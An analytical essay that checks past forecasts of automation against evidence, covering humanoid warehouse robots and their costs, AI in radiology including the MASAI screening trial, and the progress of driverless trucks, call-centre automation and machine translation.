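Companies can sell humanoid robots that nobody uses for work. Two Chinese makers, AgiBot and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000 robots in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide that year. Zhou thought that the number working was in the low thousands and that most of the others were bought for entertainment. This is one supplier's guess, but an HSBC analyst also attributes a fifth of Chinese demand to exhibitions and demonstrations.

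The best evidence comes from Agility Robotics, an Oregon company whose two-legged robot Digit carries totes (plastic storage boxes) around warehouses. In July 2024 its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, expected to roll out hundreds of Digits, with thousands planned for the following year (Fortune, 2024). To go public, Agility had to disclose its sales. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) cites net sales of $1.8 million in 2025, against an operating loss of $140 million, from the company's September 2026 filing.

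Robots brought in $1.55 million of those sales, according to Sankar's *Agility Robotics* (2026). The one order with a disclosed price was from an Agility investor, which bought five robots at $210,000 each. At that price, Agility sold about seven robots that year. Related parties accounted for nearly two-thirds of all sales. Other revenue, including rentals, training and software support, came to $213,349, which would rent two robots for a year at Agility's new list price of $8,500 a month.

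Agility Robotics sold no robots in the first half of 2026, and its revenue was only $174,362, enough to rent three or four robots, according to Nexithon Technologies. The company still raised about $465 million when it listed on Nasdaq in November (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*).

Investors are paying for a larger but conditional order book. Agility cites more than $300 million in orders for its next model, Digit v5. According to GeekWire, all of it comes from one customer's order for 1,000 robots over three years, which depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. Nexithon Technologies reports that the customer is a related party and that Agility has built about ten of the robots. Agility projects that about 800 will be at work in 2027 but doesn't plan general sales until the end of that year, so it seems likely to miss another target.

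### What the trials recorded

The best-documented warehouse job is at a Georgia site run by the logistics company GXO, where Agility's Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024. Agility's slides list three robots there. Neither company has published how many hours the robots took, so outsiders can't calculate their speed. A person moving one tote every 20 seconds would take 556 hours, or about 14 working weeks, to move 100,000.

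Agility also reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". If that means one tote in 50 goes wrong, a robot working at that person's pace would make three or four errors an hour and need somebody close by. Agility doesn't publish how often people step in. GXO's chief executive says the company has yet to earn a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. But GXO has seen the unpublished figures and will still put Digits into two more warehouses from early 2027, which is better evidence that the robots are useful than any demonstration video. It has also signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 robots from a rival maker, Apptronik.

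Some factory trials have clearer numbers. Figure reported in late 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, roughly one part every 50 seconds. In China, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error and cut the time for one step in making seat belts from 18 seconds to 12.9. With 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 760. Even that would be very good, but the trial covered only a single shift on a carefully chosen job.

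Agility's Digit robots have together logged more than 65,000 operating hours. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of stationary robots with humanlike arms between 2012 and 2018. He mentions one in an Oregon factory that had run for 35,236 hours when it was shut down in late 2025, more than half the total for Agility's entire fleet.

### What a working hour costs

Renting a Digit v5 costs $102,000 a year. Sankar calculates that this comes to about $49 an hour if the robot works one shift a day, five days a week. A warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including either taxes and benefits or an agency's markup. The robot matches the worker's hourly cost if it works roughly 330 hours a month, or about two shifts a day.

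That comparison assumes that an hour of the robot's time is worth an hour of a person's. A fuller estimate has to allow for breakdowns, speed and help from staff:

cost of one person-hour of work = (*F* / (*H* × *u*) + *a* × *w*) / *v*

*F* is the monthly cost of the robot and *H* its scheduled hours. *u* is uptime, the share of those hours when it runs. *a* is the share of its running time when a worker has to help, *w* is that worker's hourly cost, and *v* is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

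If a customer rents for three years and spreads the $25,000 installation fee over that time, *F* is $9,194. This example also assumes that the robot runs for 90% of its scheduled hours and needs help for 5% of its running time from a worker who costs $26 an hour. Only the rental and installation prices come from Agility, because it does not publish Digit's uptime or speed.

| Schedule | At a person's speed | At 70% of a person's speed |
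|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour shift, five days a week | $60 | $86 |
| Two shifts, five days a week | $31 | $44 |
| 20 hours a day, seven days a week | $18 | $26 |

At 70% speed, the robot breaks even with the worker only if it runs almost around the clock. Agility says Digit can work up to 20 hours a day, but many warehouses don't have 20 hours of work for it.

Buying is cheaper than renting if the robot lasts. Agility asks about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or $6,667 a month over five years. If the robot wears out after three years, the monthly cost rises to $9,111, about the same as renting. Agility wrote off $2.8 million of equipment in 2025, and Sankar suspects that this was for older Digits retired early. At Tesla, Musk also wants to be sure that an Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

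Mass production could greatly reduce these costs. Agility says the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000 and expects that to fall to $30,000 if it makes 10,000 robots a year. Its own cost per robot for parts, installation and service, spread over five years, would then fall from $4,000 to $2,000 a month. At a rent of $2,000 a month, even the slow robot on two shifts would cost $11 per person-hour, though Agility would make no profit. But customers would first have to order thousands of robots at the high price, or investors would have to cover the losses.

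Safety limits where humanoid robots can work. Agility's existing Digit robots need barriers separating them from people, and the company is counting on Digit v5 to work without barriers. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. Brooks notes that lighter robots are less dangerous but can't carry much or support an elderly person.

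### The race that came early

Respondents to the 2022 researcher survey expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets by 2032. On 19 April 2026 Lightning, a humanoid from the Chinese phone maker Honor, ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record is 57:20. Lightning averaged 11:57 per 5 km, and no person has run that distance in under 12:30.

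Nobody staged the 5 km race in the survey, but Lightning very probably could have won it. Lightning navigated the half-marathon course on its own, while people steered about 60% of the robots by remote control, including one that finished in 48:19. Near the end, Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and people helped it up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). A strict judge might disqualify it from the half-marathon for receiving help, but the fall came long after the first 5 km.

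The milestone arrived about six years earlier than the 2022 forecast of 2032, and about two years earlier than the pooled 2016 forecast of about 2028. Progress was very uneven. At the first such race, in 2025, only six of 21 robots finished, and the winner took 2:40:42, more than three times as long as Lightning took. Based on that race, the 2032 forecast would have seemed quite reasonable.

### Why legs improved faster than hands

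Engineers can teach a robot to run with almost all of the training done in simulation. They build a virtual copy of the robot and let a program send commands to its motors. A score rises with speed and drops when the robot falls or wastes energy, and the program gradually shifts towards commands that raise the score. If 4,000 copies practise at once, they gather eleven years of experience in a day. The engineers also vary the virtual robot's weight, motor strength and grip on the ground, so that the program still works when the real robot differs a little from the copy.

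Training in simulation works well for running. A foot meets hard ground in one place, which a simulator can model accurately enough, and the motion repeats, so a robot can often correct a bad step with the next one. A hand packing a bag touches soft material in many places at once, and a small error in the simulated friction determines whether the grip holds. Scoring how well a bag is packed is also much harder than scoring speed. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, but even with this single rigid object, the hand managed the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time.

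Tesla plans to train Optimus first on data about human movements and then through practice in simulation and the real world, according to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*. It wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this "Optimus Academy", so it would need thousands of durable hands before it had the data to make them skilful. Tesla's engineers call the hand one of the hardest parts of the hardware. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear.

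Simulation explains only part of the race result. The roboticist Alan Fern thinks the result reflects Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any scientific advance. Lightning has legs about three feet long and a liquid-cooling system, and better hardware may well account for much of the improvement since 2025. Fern also doubts that running fast will make a robot productive, and he seems right about most factory jobs.

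### Brooks's prediction about dexterity

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. His main complaint is that they train on video, which leaves out touch. The household results weaken that argument somewhat, since Physical Intelligence's robots did most of Holson's chores without force sensors. Brooks also wrote in January that humanoids had demonstrated no practical work, which understated what Digit had done.

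The makers mostly agree with Brooks about the current state of humanoids. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s, which was the right idea before the technology was ready. The makers disagree with Brooks about how long the current limits will last. Musk accepts that the hand is the main hardware problem but expects to solve it, along with the robot's AI and reliability, around the end of 2027.

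Brooks's prediction will be hard to grade because "pathetic" has no measurable threshold, and he allows that robots' dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. He also expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change, as successful robots keep the name but use wheels instead of legs and simple grippers instead of five-fingered hands. Sunday's laundry robot, Memo, already has wheels.

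## Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. This part of their work doesn't require the dexterity that robots lack. The images are already digital, and hospitals hold millions of old scans with a doctor's report attached. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, recalls that the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton didn't object.

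Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, gives a slightly paraphrased version with a later date: "it might be ten years but we got plenty of radiologists already". The deadline for his prediction therefore fell between late 2021 and November 2026.

In May 2025 Hinton acknowledged that he had spoken too broadly, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI has come fairly close to meeting this narrower prediction, but that doesn't justify his advice against training new radiologists. Training takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished at about the end of his five-year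 forecast. The advice was good only if AI was going to leave radiologists with little to do by then.

### Training places, vacancies and pay

American hospitals ignored the advice and offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). The share of places filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%, but the number of new trainees still rose by about 20. RT Medical suggests that talk of AI replacing radiologists may be discouraging some students.

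The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). In May 2026 a recruiting firm counted 7,469 radiologist job postings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. WFTV puts the workforce at about 37,500, so there was about one posting for every five radiologists, though employers may advertise the same job more than once.

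Average radiologist pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives $520,000, probably the previous year's figure, and puts it 48% above the 2015 level. Together, the figures imply that pay rose a little over 60% in about a decade, or roughly 20% after inflation.

Britain is short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that in 2024 the health service had 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed, and expected the gap to reach 39% by 2029. National scales largely fix consultants' pay, so the shortage shows up in other spending. In 2024 the service paid £325 million for outside reporting, extra shifts and temporary staff.

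### One scan, from request to treatment

Suppose a hospital patient has abdominal pain and a doctor requests an ultrasound. The radiologist sees in the notes that the patient had bowel surgery last year and changes the request to a CT scan. The radiologist reads several hundred images, checks last year's scan to see whether a spot on the liver has grown, and dictates a report. If the scan shows an abscess, the radiologist phones the surgeon, explains the options to the patient and may drain the abscess with a needle, guided by more images.

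AI can now do much of the middle of this sequence, though a person still has to drain an abscess. Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies, reads whole examinations, compares them with earlier ones and writes reports (Hollon, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, 2026). Rad AI says its product, which is already on sale, saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of their reports. Another company, Aidoc, has used more than 20,000 cases to test a tool that drafts the whole report, but the tool is still investigational (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026).

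A study that followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that interpretation, each radiologist could handle at most 1.56 times as many patients, so a hospital with 100 radiologists would still need at least 64 to do the same work.

The 36% figure doesn't apply to every radiologist. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many now work from home and rarely speak to patients. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. If the shift lasted ten hours, he had three or four minutes for each study and almost no time for anything else. If a radiologist spends 85% of the day reading, fully automating that work would leave only 15% of the job, so Hinton's advice would have been much better for people planning that kind of career.

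### From single findings to whole scans

Most tools that hospitals can buy detect one finding in one type of image, such as a lung nodule in a chest CT. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models, but about 60% are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. To cover an ordinary day's work, a radiologist would have to run dozens of models and combine the results.

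Running many tools also produces many false alarms. If a hospital runs 50 detectors on a healthy patient's scan, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, they will produce 2.5 false alarms on average and at least one 92% of the time. A radiologist then has to check each alarm. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down for this reason.

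Models that read a whole scan are an advance on this. In September 2026 Alibaba's research arm and a hospital in Hangzhou published RADAR, a model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs and structures. *RADAR* describes training the model on more than 400,000 CT examinations and doctors' existing reports on them, so nobody had to outline tumours by hand. The model first separates the organs, then links each one to the sentences about it in the report.

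RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on almost 40,000 examinations. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has a condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On scans of 300 patients, RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The test probably overstates the model's advantage a little, because radiologists normally also know the patient's symptoms, history and blood results. A broad model also still has the false-alarm problem. If it correctly cleared 99% of healthy patients for each condition, checking for 146 conditions would still produce an average of about 1.5 false alarms per healthy patient's scan.

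Recent models have also reduced another old problem, poor results at new hospitals. Differences in scanners and data recording had cut some tools' performance by as much as 20 percentage points. Developers often didn't find this out in advance. Among models from 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital. RADAR's AUC was still about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). The outside hospitals' data covered fewer conditions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But RADAR's result probably isn't a fluke, because Stanford's Merlin, another model for abdominal CT, also held up on more than 44,000 outside scans (AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*).

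### General models on difficult cases

General-purpose models started much further behind. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases in September 2025. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Singh (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51% two months later.

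The same laboratory's second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and also tests whether a model knows when it may be wrong. A correct answer given with full confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, a fully confident answer earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

of the available points, so guessing is worse than silence whenever *p* is below one half. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the best model was almost level with the radiologists. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from confident mistakes. Newer models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may have narrowed it.

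Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (*ClinEdge*, October 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases. The systems tended to stop reading an image after the first finding, a common mistake among human radiologists known as "satisfaction of search". The researchers chose cases that would defeat pattern matching, so the results don't show how often the systems fail on ordinary scans. Training on hospital data seems to help, since Neuro-VL, which was trained on such data, beat the leading general models on brain scans and was harder to mislead with false information about the patient.

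Whether Hinton's prediction came true depends on whether "better" refers to single findings or whole scans. It came true almost immediately for single findings, when a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017. No comparable model existed for whole scans at the five-year date. By the ten-year date, the prediction was partly met, because RADAR outperformed most radiologists on one common type of scan but general models still did worse than radiologists on hard cases.

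### Trials with patients

American clinics had already learned that a good test result may not carry over to patients. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which radiologists did better with the software than without it. By 2010, clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

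Over-reliance may explain part of this. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, presumably because readers assumed that a film without a prompt showed no cancer. The software was primitive by today's standards, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found newer studies in which accuracy also fell sharply when the AI was wrong, though most of these studies were small or not randomised.

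The Swedish MASAI trial is much stronger evidence, and it favours AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

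| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are the best check on what the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI raised their rate by no more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its target because the whole interval is below 1.20, but the interval also includes 1, so the result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

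Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Some of these women will have benefited from early treatment, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. This isn't settled, because the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

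AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The most it could have cut was 50%, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The same method would cut far less in the US, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### Who signs the report and who pays

Replacing the only radiologist who reads a scan is much harder than replacing the second of two. The FDA lets companies sell a tool that assists a doctor if it performs as well as tools already on the market. A tool that works alone must also reject images it can't read reliably, such as those that are blurred or come from an unusual scanner. General models did worst against radiologists at identifying such images, so better accuracy alone won't get them approved.

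IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, is one of the few tools cleared to work alone. It accepts only adults not already diagnosed with such damage, needs two sharp, correctly centred photographs, and must refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor. Abdominal CT scans can't easily meet such conditions, because patients who need them often have several illnesses, old surgical scars or metal implants.

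Liability is a separate obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and a faulty program could repeat an error in thousands of patients. Many insurers therefore cover only scans that a licensed doctor has reviewed. IDx-DR's maker addresses this by promising to compensate clinics for the program's mistakes if the clinics followed the instructions. Other makers could make the same promise, but it would cost much more for a tool that looks for 146 conditions.

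Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. A hospital that let AI work alone, even with an approved and insured tool, would save the radiologist's time but lose the payment. Better models would not change this rule directly, though governments may eventually change it in response to results like MASAI's.

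### Cheaper reading and more scans

Faster reading can also increase radiologists' total work. Suppose a department does 1,000 scans a week, and each takes a radiologist 25 minutes, with 9 spent on reading and 16 on everything else, which matches the 36% share. AI then halves the reading time.

| Scans a week | Radiologist's time per scan | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, before AI | 25 minutes | 417 |
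| 1,000, reading time halved | 20.5 minutes | 342 |
| 1,220, reading time halved | 20.5 minutes | 417 |
| 1,600, reading time halved | 20.5 minutes | 547 |
| 1,600, AI does all the reading | 16 minutes | 427 |

A 22% rise in scans cancels the saving, and a 60% rise leaves the department busier than before even if AI reads every scan.

Imaging per 1,000 insured patients in the US has risen by 60% before, between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images. Productivity at Vancouver General rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT when it made the switch. Mousa attributes much of the growth in imaging to faster results, since the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38.

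Lower prices alone probably couldn't have the same effect. If the radiologist's time makes up a fifth of a scan's cost, halving the reading time cuts the cost by only 3.6%. Demand would have to grow by more than 5% for each 1% fall in cost to produce 22% more scans. Shorter waits and faster scanners are more plausible causes. Ageing patients and wider insurance coverage would have raised demand without AI, and may explain most of the 25% rise in American radiologists' caseloads between 2018 and early 2025.

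More scans also require more people to run the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area was short of 600 imaging technologists in November 2026, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

For now, AI would probably save too little of radiologists' time to make up for the shortage. In RADAR's test with 26 radiologists, AI prompts raised the share of disease they caught by about 10% and cut their reading time by 30.7%. If every American radiologist read that much faster and spent 36% of the day reading, they would save about 11% of their working time. That would be equivalent to adding 4,700 radiologists, fewer than the 7,469 radiologist job postings in the country.

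## Other occupations expected to be automated

Most other occupations are less short of staff than radiology, so any time AI saves in them should reduce employment sooner. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations within "perhaps a decade or two", or between 2023 and 2033. The table lists some of their estimates alongside job counts from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

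| Occupation | Probability given in 2013 | US jobs, 2012 | US jobs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 94% | 277,000 | 376,000 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% | 1.7 million | 2.2 million |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | 2.4 million | 2.8 million |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 344,000 | 121,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 64,000 | 75,000 |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | 760,000 | 865,000 |

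The ranking has been a poor guide to employment so far. Paralegal jobs grew by more than a third, while programmer jobs fell by almost two-thirds. Part of that fall is relabelling, because the bureau counts most people who also design software as software developers. Frey and Osborne forecast what computers could do, not how many jobs would disappear, and the later end of their range has not yet arrived.

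### Truck drivers

In the 2016 researcher survey, the median forecast for machines that drive trucks better and more cheaply than people was 2027, so it is not yet due. Companies expected driverless trucks sooner. Aurora, the leading American developer, planned to start a driverless service at the end of 2023 but started it in the spring of 2025, on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. It later added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso and extended it to Phoenix.

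Aurora's finances suggest that its driverless fleet was still tiny in mid-2026. According to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), the company aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, bringing in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. Its second-quarter revenue was $2 million, which is what 20 such trucks would earn in a quarter. The actual number of trucks could be higher if they were often idle, or lower if some of the revenue came from trucks with a driver. According to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), the driverless trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June, a distance four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year.

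Other companies add little to the total. Kodiak runs driverless trucks on private roads in the West Texas oil fields, and Volvo and its partners launched an autonomous service in Texas in the autumn, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). In October, *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* (Herger, 2026) still described driverless trucks as rare on public roads.

Aurora wants at least $0.85 a mile from carriers that own their trucks and subscribe to its software. A human driver costs roughly $1 a mile in wages and benefits, so the saving per mile is small. Carriers gain more from the extra driving hours, since US rules let a driver spend only 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest, and the 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes about 15.

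The manufacturer Roush aims to be building Aurora-equipped trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). If each truck did the work of two drivers, a year's output at that rate would replace about one in 1,100 American truck drivers. Hirschbach, the biggest announced customer, has signed only a memorandum of understanding, for 500 trucks in 2027 and 2028.

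### Call centres

In April 2024 K Krithivasan, the head of the Indian outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services, forecast a "minimal" need for call centres in as soon as a year, according to the Australian Financial Review's *AI could kill call centres, says boss of Tata IT business* (2024). CX Today quotes him as qualifying this with "in an ideal phase". Sam Altman said in July 2025 that some jobs would be "totally, totally gone", with customer support as his clearest example, but gave no date. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Altman was "delighted to be wrong" about the speed of job losses. Krithivasan no longer expects AI to disrupt outsourcing, according to Storyboard18.

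Krithivasan's date was wrong by a wide margin, but the decline began within months of his forecast. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent drop was the steepest. At the average pace since the peak, though, call-centre employment would take about 30 years to halve.

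AI is probably one cause of the decline, which started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose and fell with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. A general slump in office work can't explain this difference, but customers' move to apps and websites might explain part of it. Revelio also bases its counts largely on online professional profiles, which not every call-centre worker has.

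Contact-centre and business-process companies in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But the country has only around a tenth of the world's contact-centre agents, so it can gain jobs while the world loses them, particularly if companies are moving work there from richer countries. AI may even help the Philippines gain jobs. An early translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that software that removes language barriers may now be making it easier to hire across borders.

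In 2022 the industry's association expected the wider Philippine outsourcing sector to employ 2.5 million people by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, and the low end is below the 1.9 million employed in 2025. The association blames AI, changes in what clients buy and foreign competition. The Straits Times reports that the old target needed 9.6% growth a year, compared with an actual 3.7% in 2025, so it may have been unrealistic even without AI.

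In the United States, Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* cites a count of 2.6 million customer-contact workers in 2025, already below the government's projection for 2034. Simple AI sells automated phone agents and so benefits from this claim, but the decline it reports is consistent with Revelio's data.

Most employers have not cut staff because of AI. In an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner, 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI, and 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers (Gartner, 2025). Many companies use AI to assist agents, and one study found that agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with this help. At that rate, the same number of calls would need 13% fewer agents, but call volumes have been growing. Replacing agents with AI may not save much, since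 Gartner expects an AI resolution to cost more than $3 by 2030, more than many offshore agents cost per resolution.

Gartner (2022) forecast that AI would automate one in ten contact-centre agent interactions by 2026, up from 1.6%, and cut labour costs by $80 billion. Nobody publishes the worldwide totals needed to check this, but the saving is large for that much automation. Spread over the 17 million agents Gartner counted, it is about $4,700 each. If automating a tenth of the work saved a tenth of the wages, the average agent would have to cost $47,000 a year, far more than one does in Manila or Bangalore. Much of the saving would therefore have to come from software that shortens the remaining calls.

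### Companies that cut service staff and hired again

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents and handling two-thirds of its customer chats, taking an average of two minutes per chat instead of 11 (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 it started hiring people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a human.

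Siemiatkowski denies that this was a retreat. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, he said that the chatbot still handled 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people, and that Klarna was hiring for "higher-end conversations". These worker equivalents are rough. When Klarna claimed that the chatbot did the work of 700 agents, it had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about twice as many per agent as in the later figure, though the later conversations may have been harder.

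Klarna's accounts show a smaller saving than its announcements suggest. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. The number of users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The company still expects to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 by not replacing everyone who leaves (Fortune, 2026).

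The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts linked to its voice bot. It acknowledged to Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The 45 jobs represented fewer than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff. Information Age also lists IBM among the companies that rehired, but IBM's chief executive said that AI had replaced a couple of hundred human-resources workers and that the company spent the savings on programmers and salespeople.

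In some studies, about a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI have rehired some of them or regretted the decision, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). That figure includes companies that regretted the decision but didn't rehire anyone, so the share that reversed course must be smaller. Other companies have made far larger cuts than the Commonwealth Bank did. Salesforce went from about 9,000 support workers to 5,000 and credited its AI agents, according to Customer Experience Dive. Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. The forecast is not yet due, and the new titles will make it hard to check.

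### Translators and legal staff

Machine translation reached the level of a fluent amateur about when researchers expected, yet the US had more translators in 2024 than in 2012. However, Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local job markets in the US and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that about 28,000 more translation jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023, which is more than a third of the occupation's current size.

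Employment counts also miss much of what happens to freelancers, who may lose income while staying in the occupation. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. The most worried translators may have been more likely to respond. Many translators now correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, usually at a lower rate.

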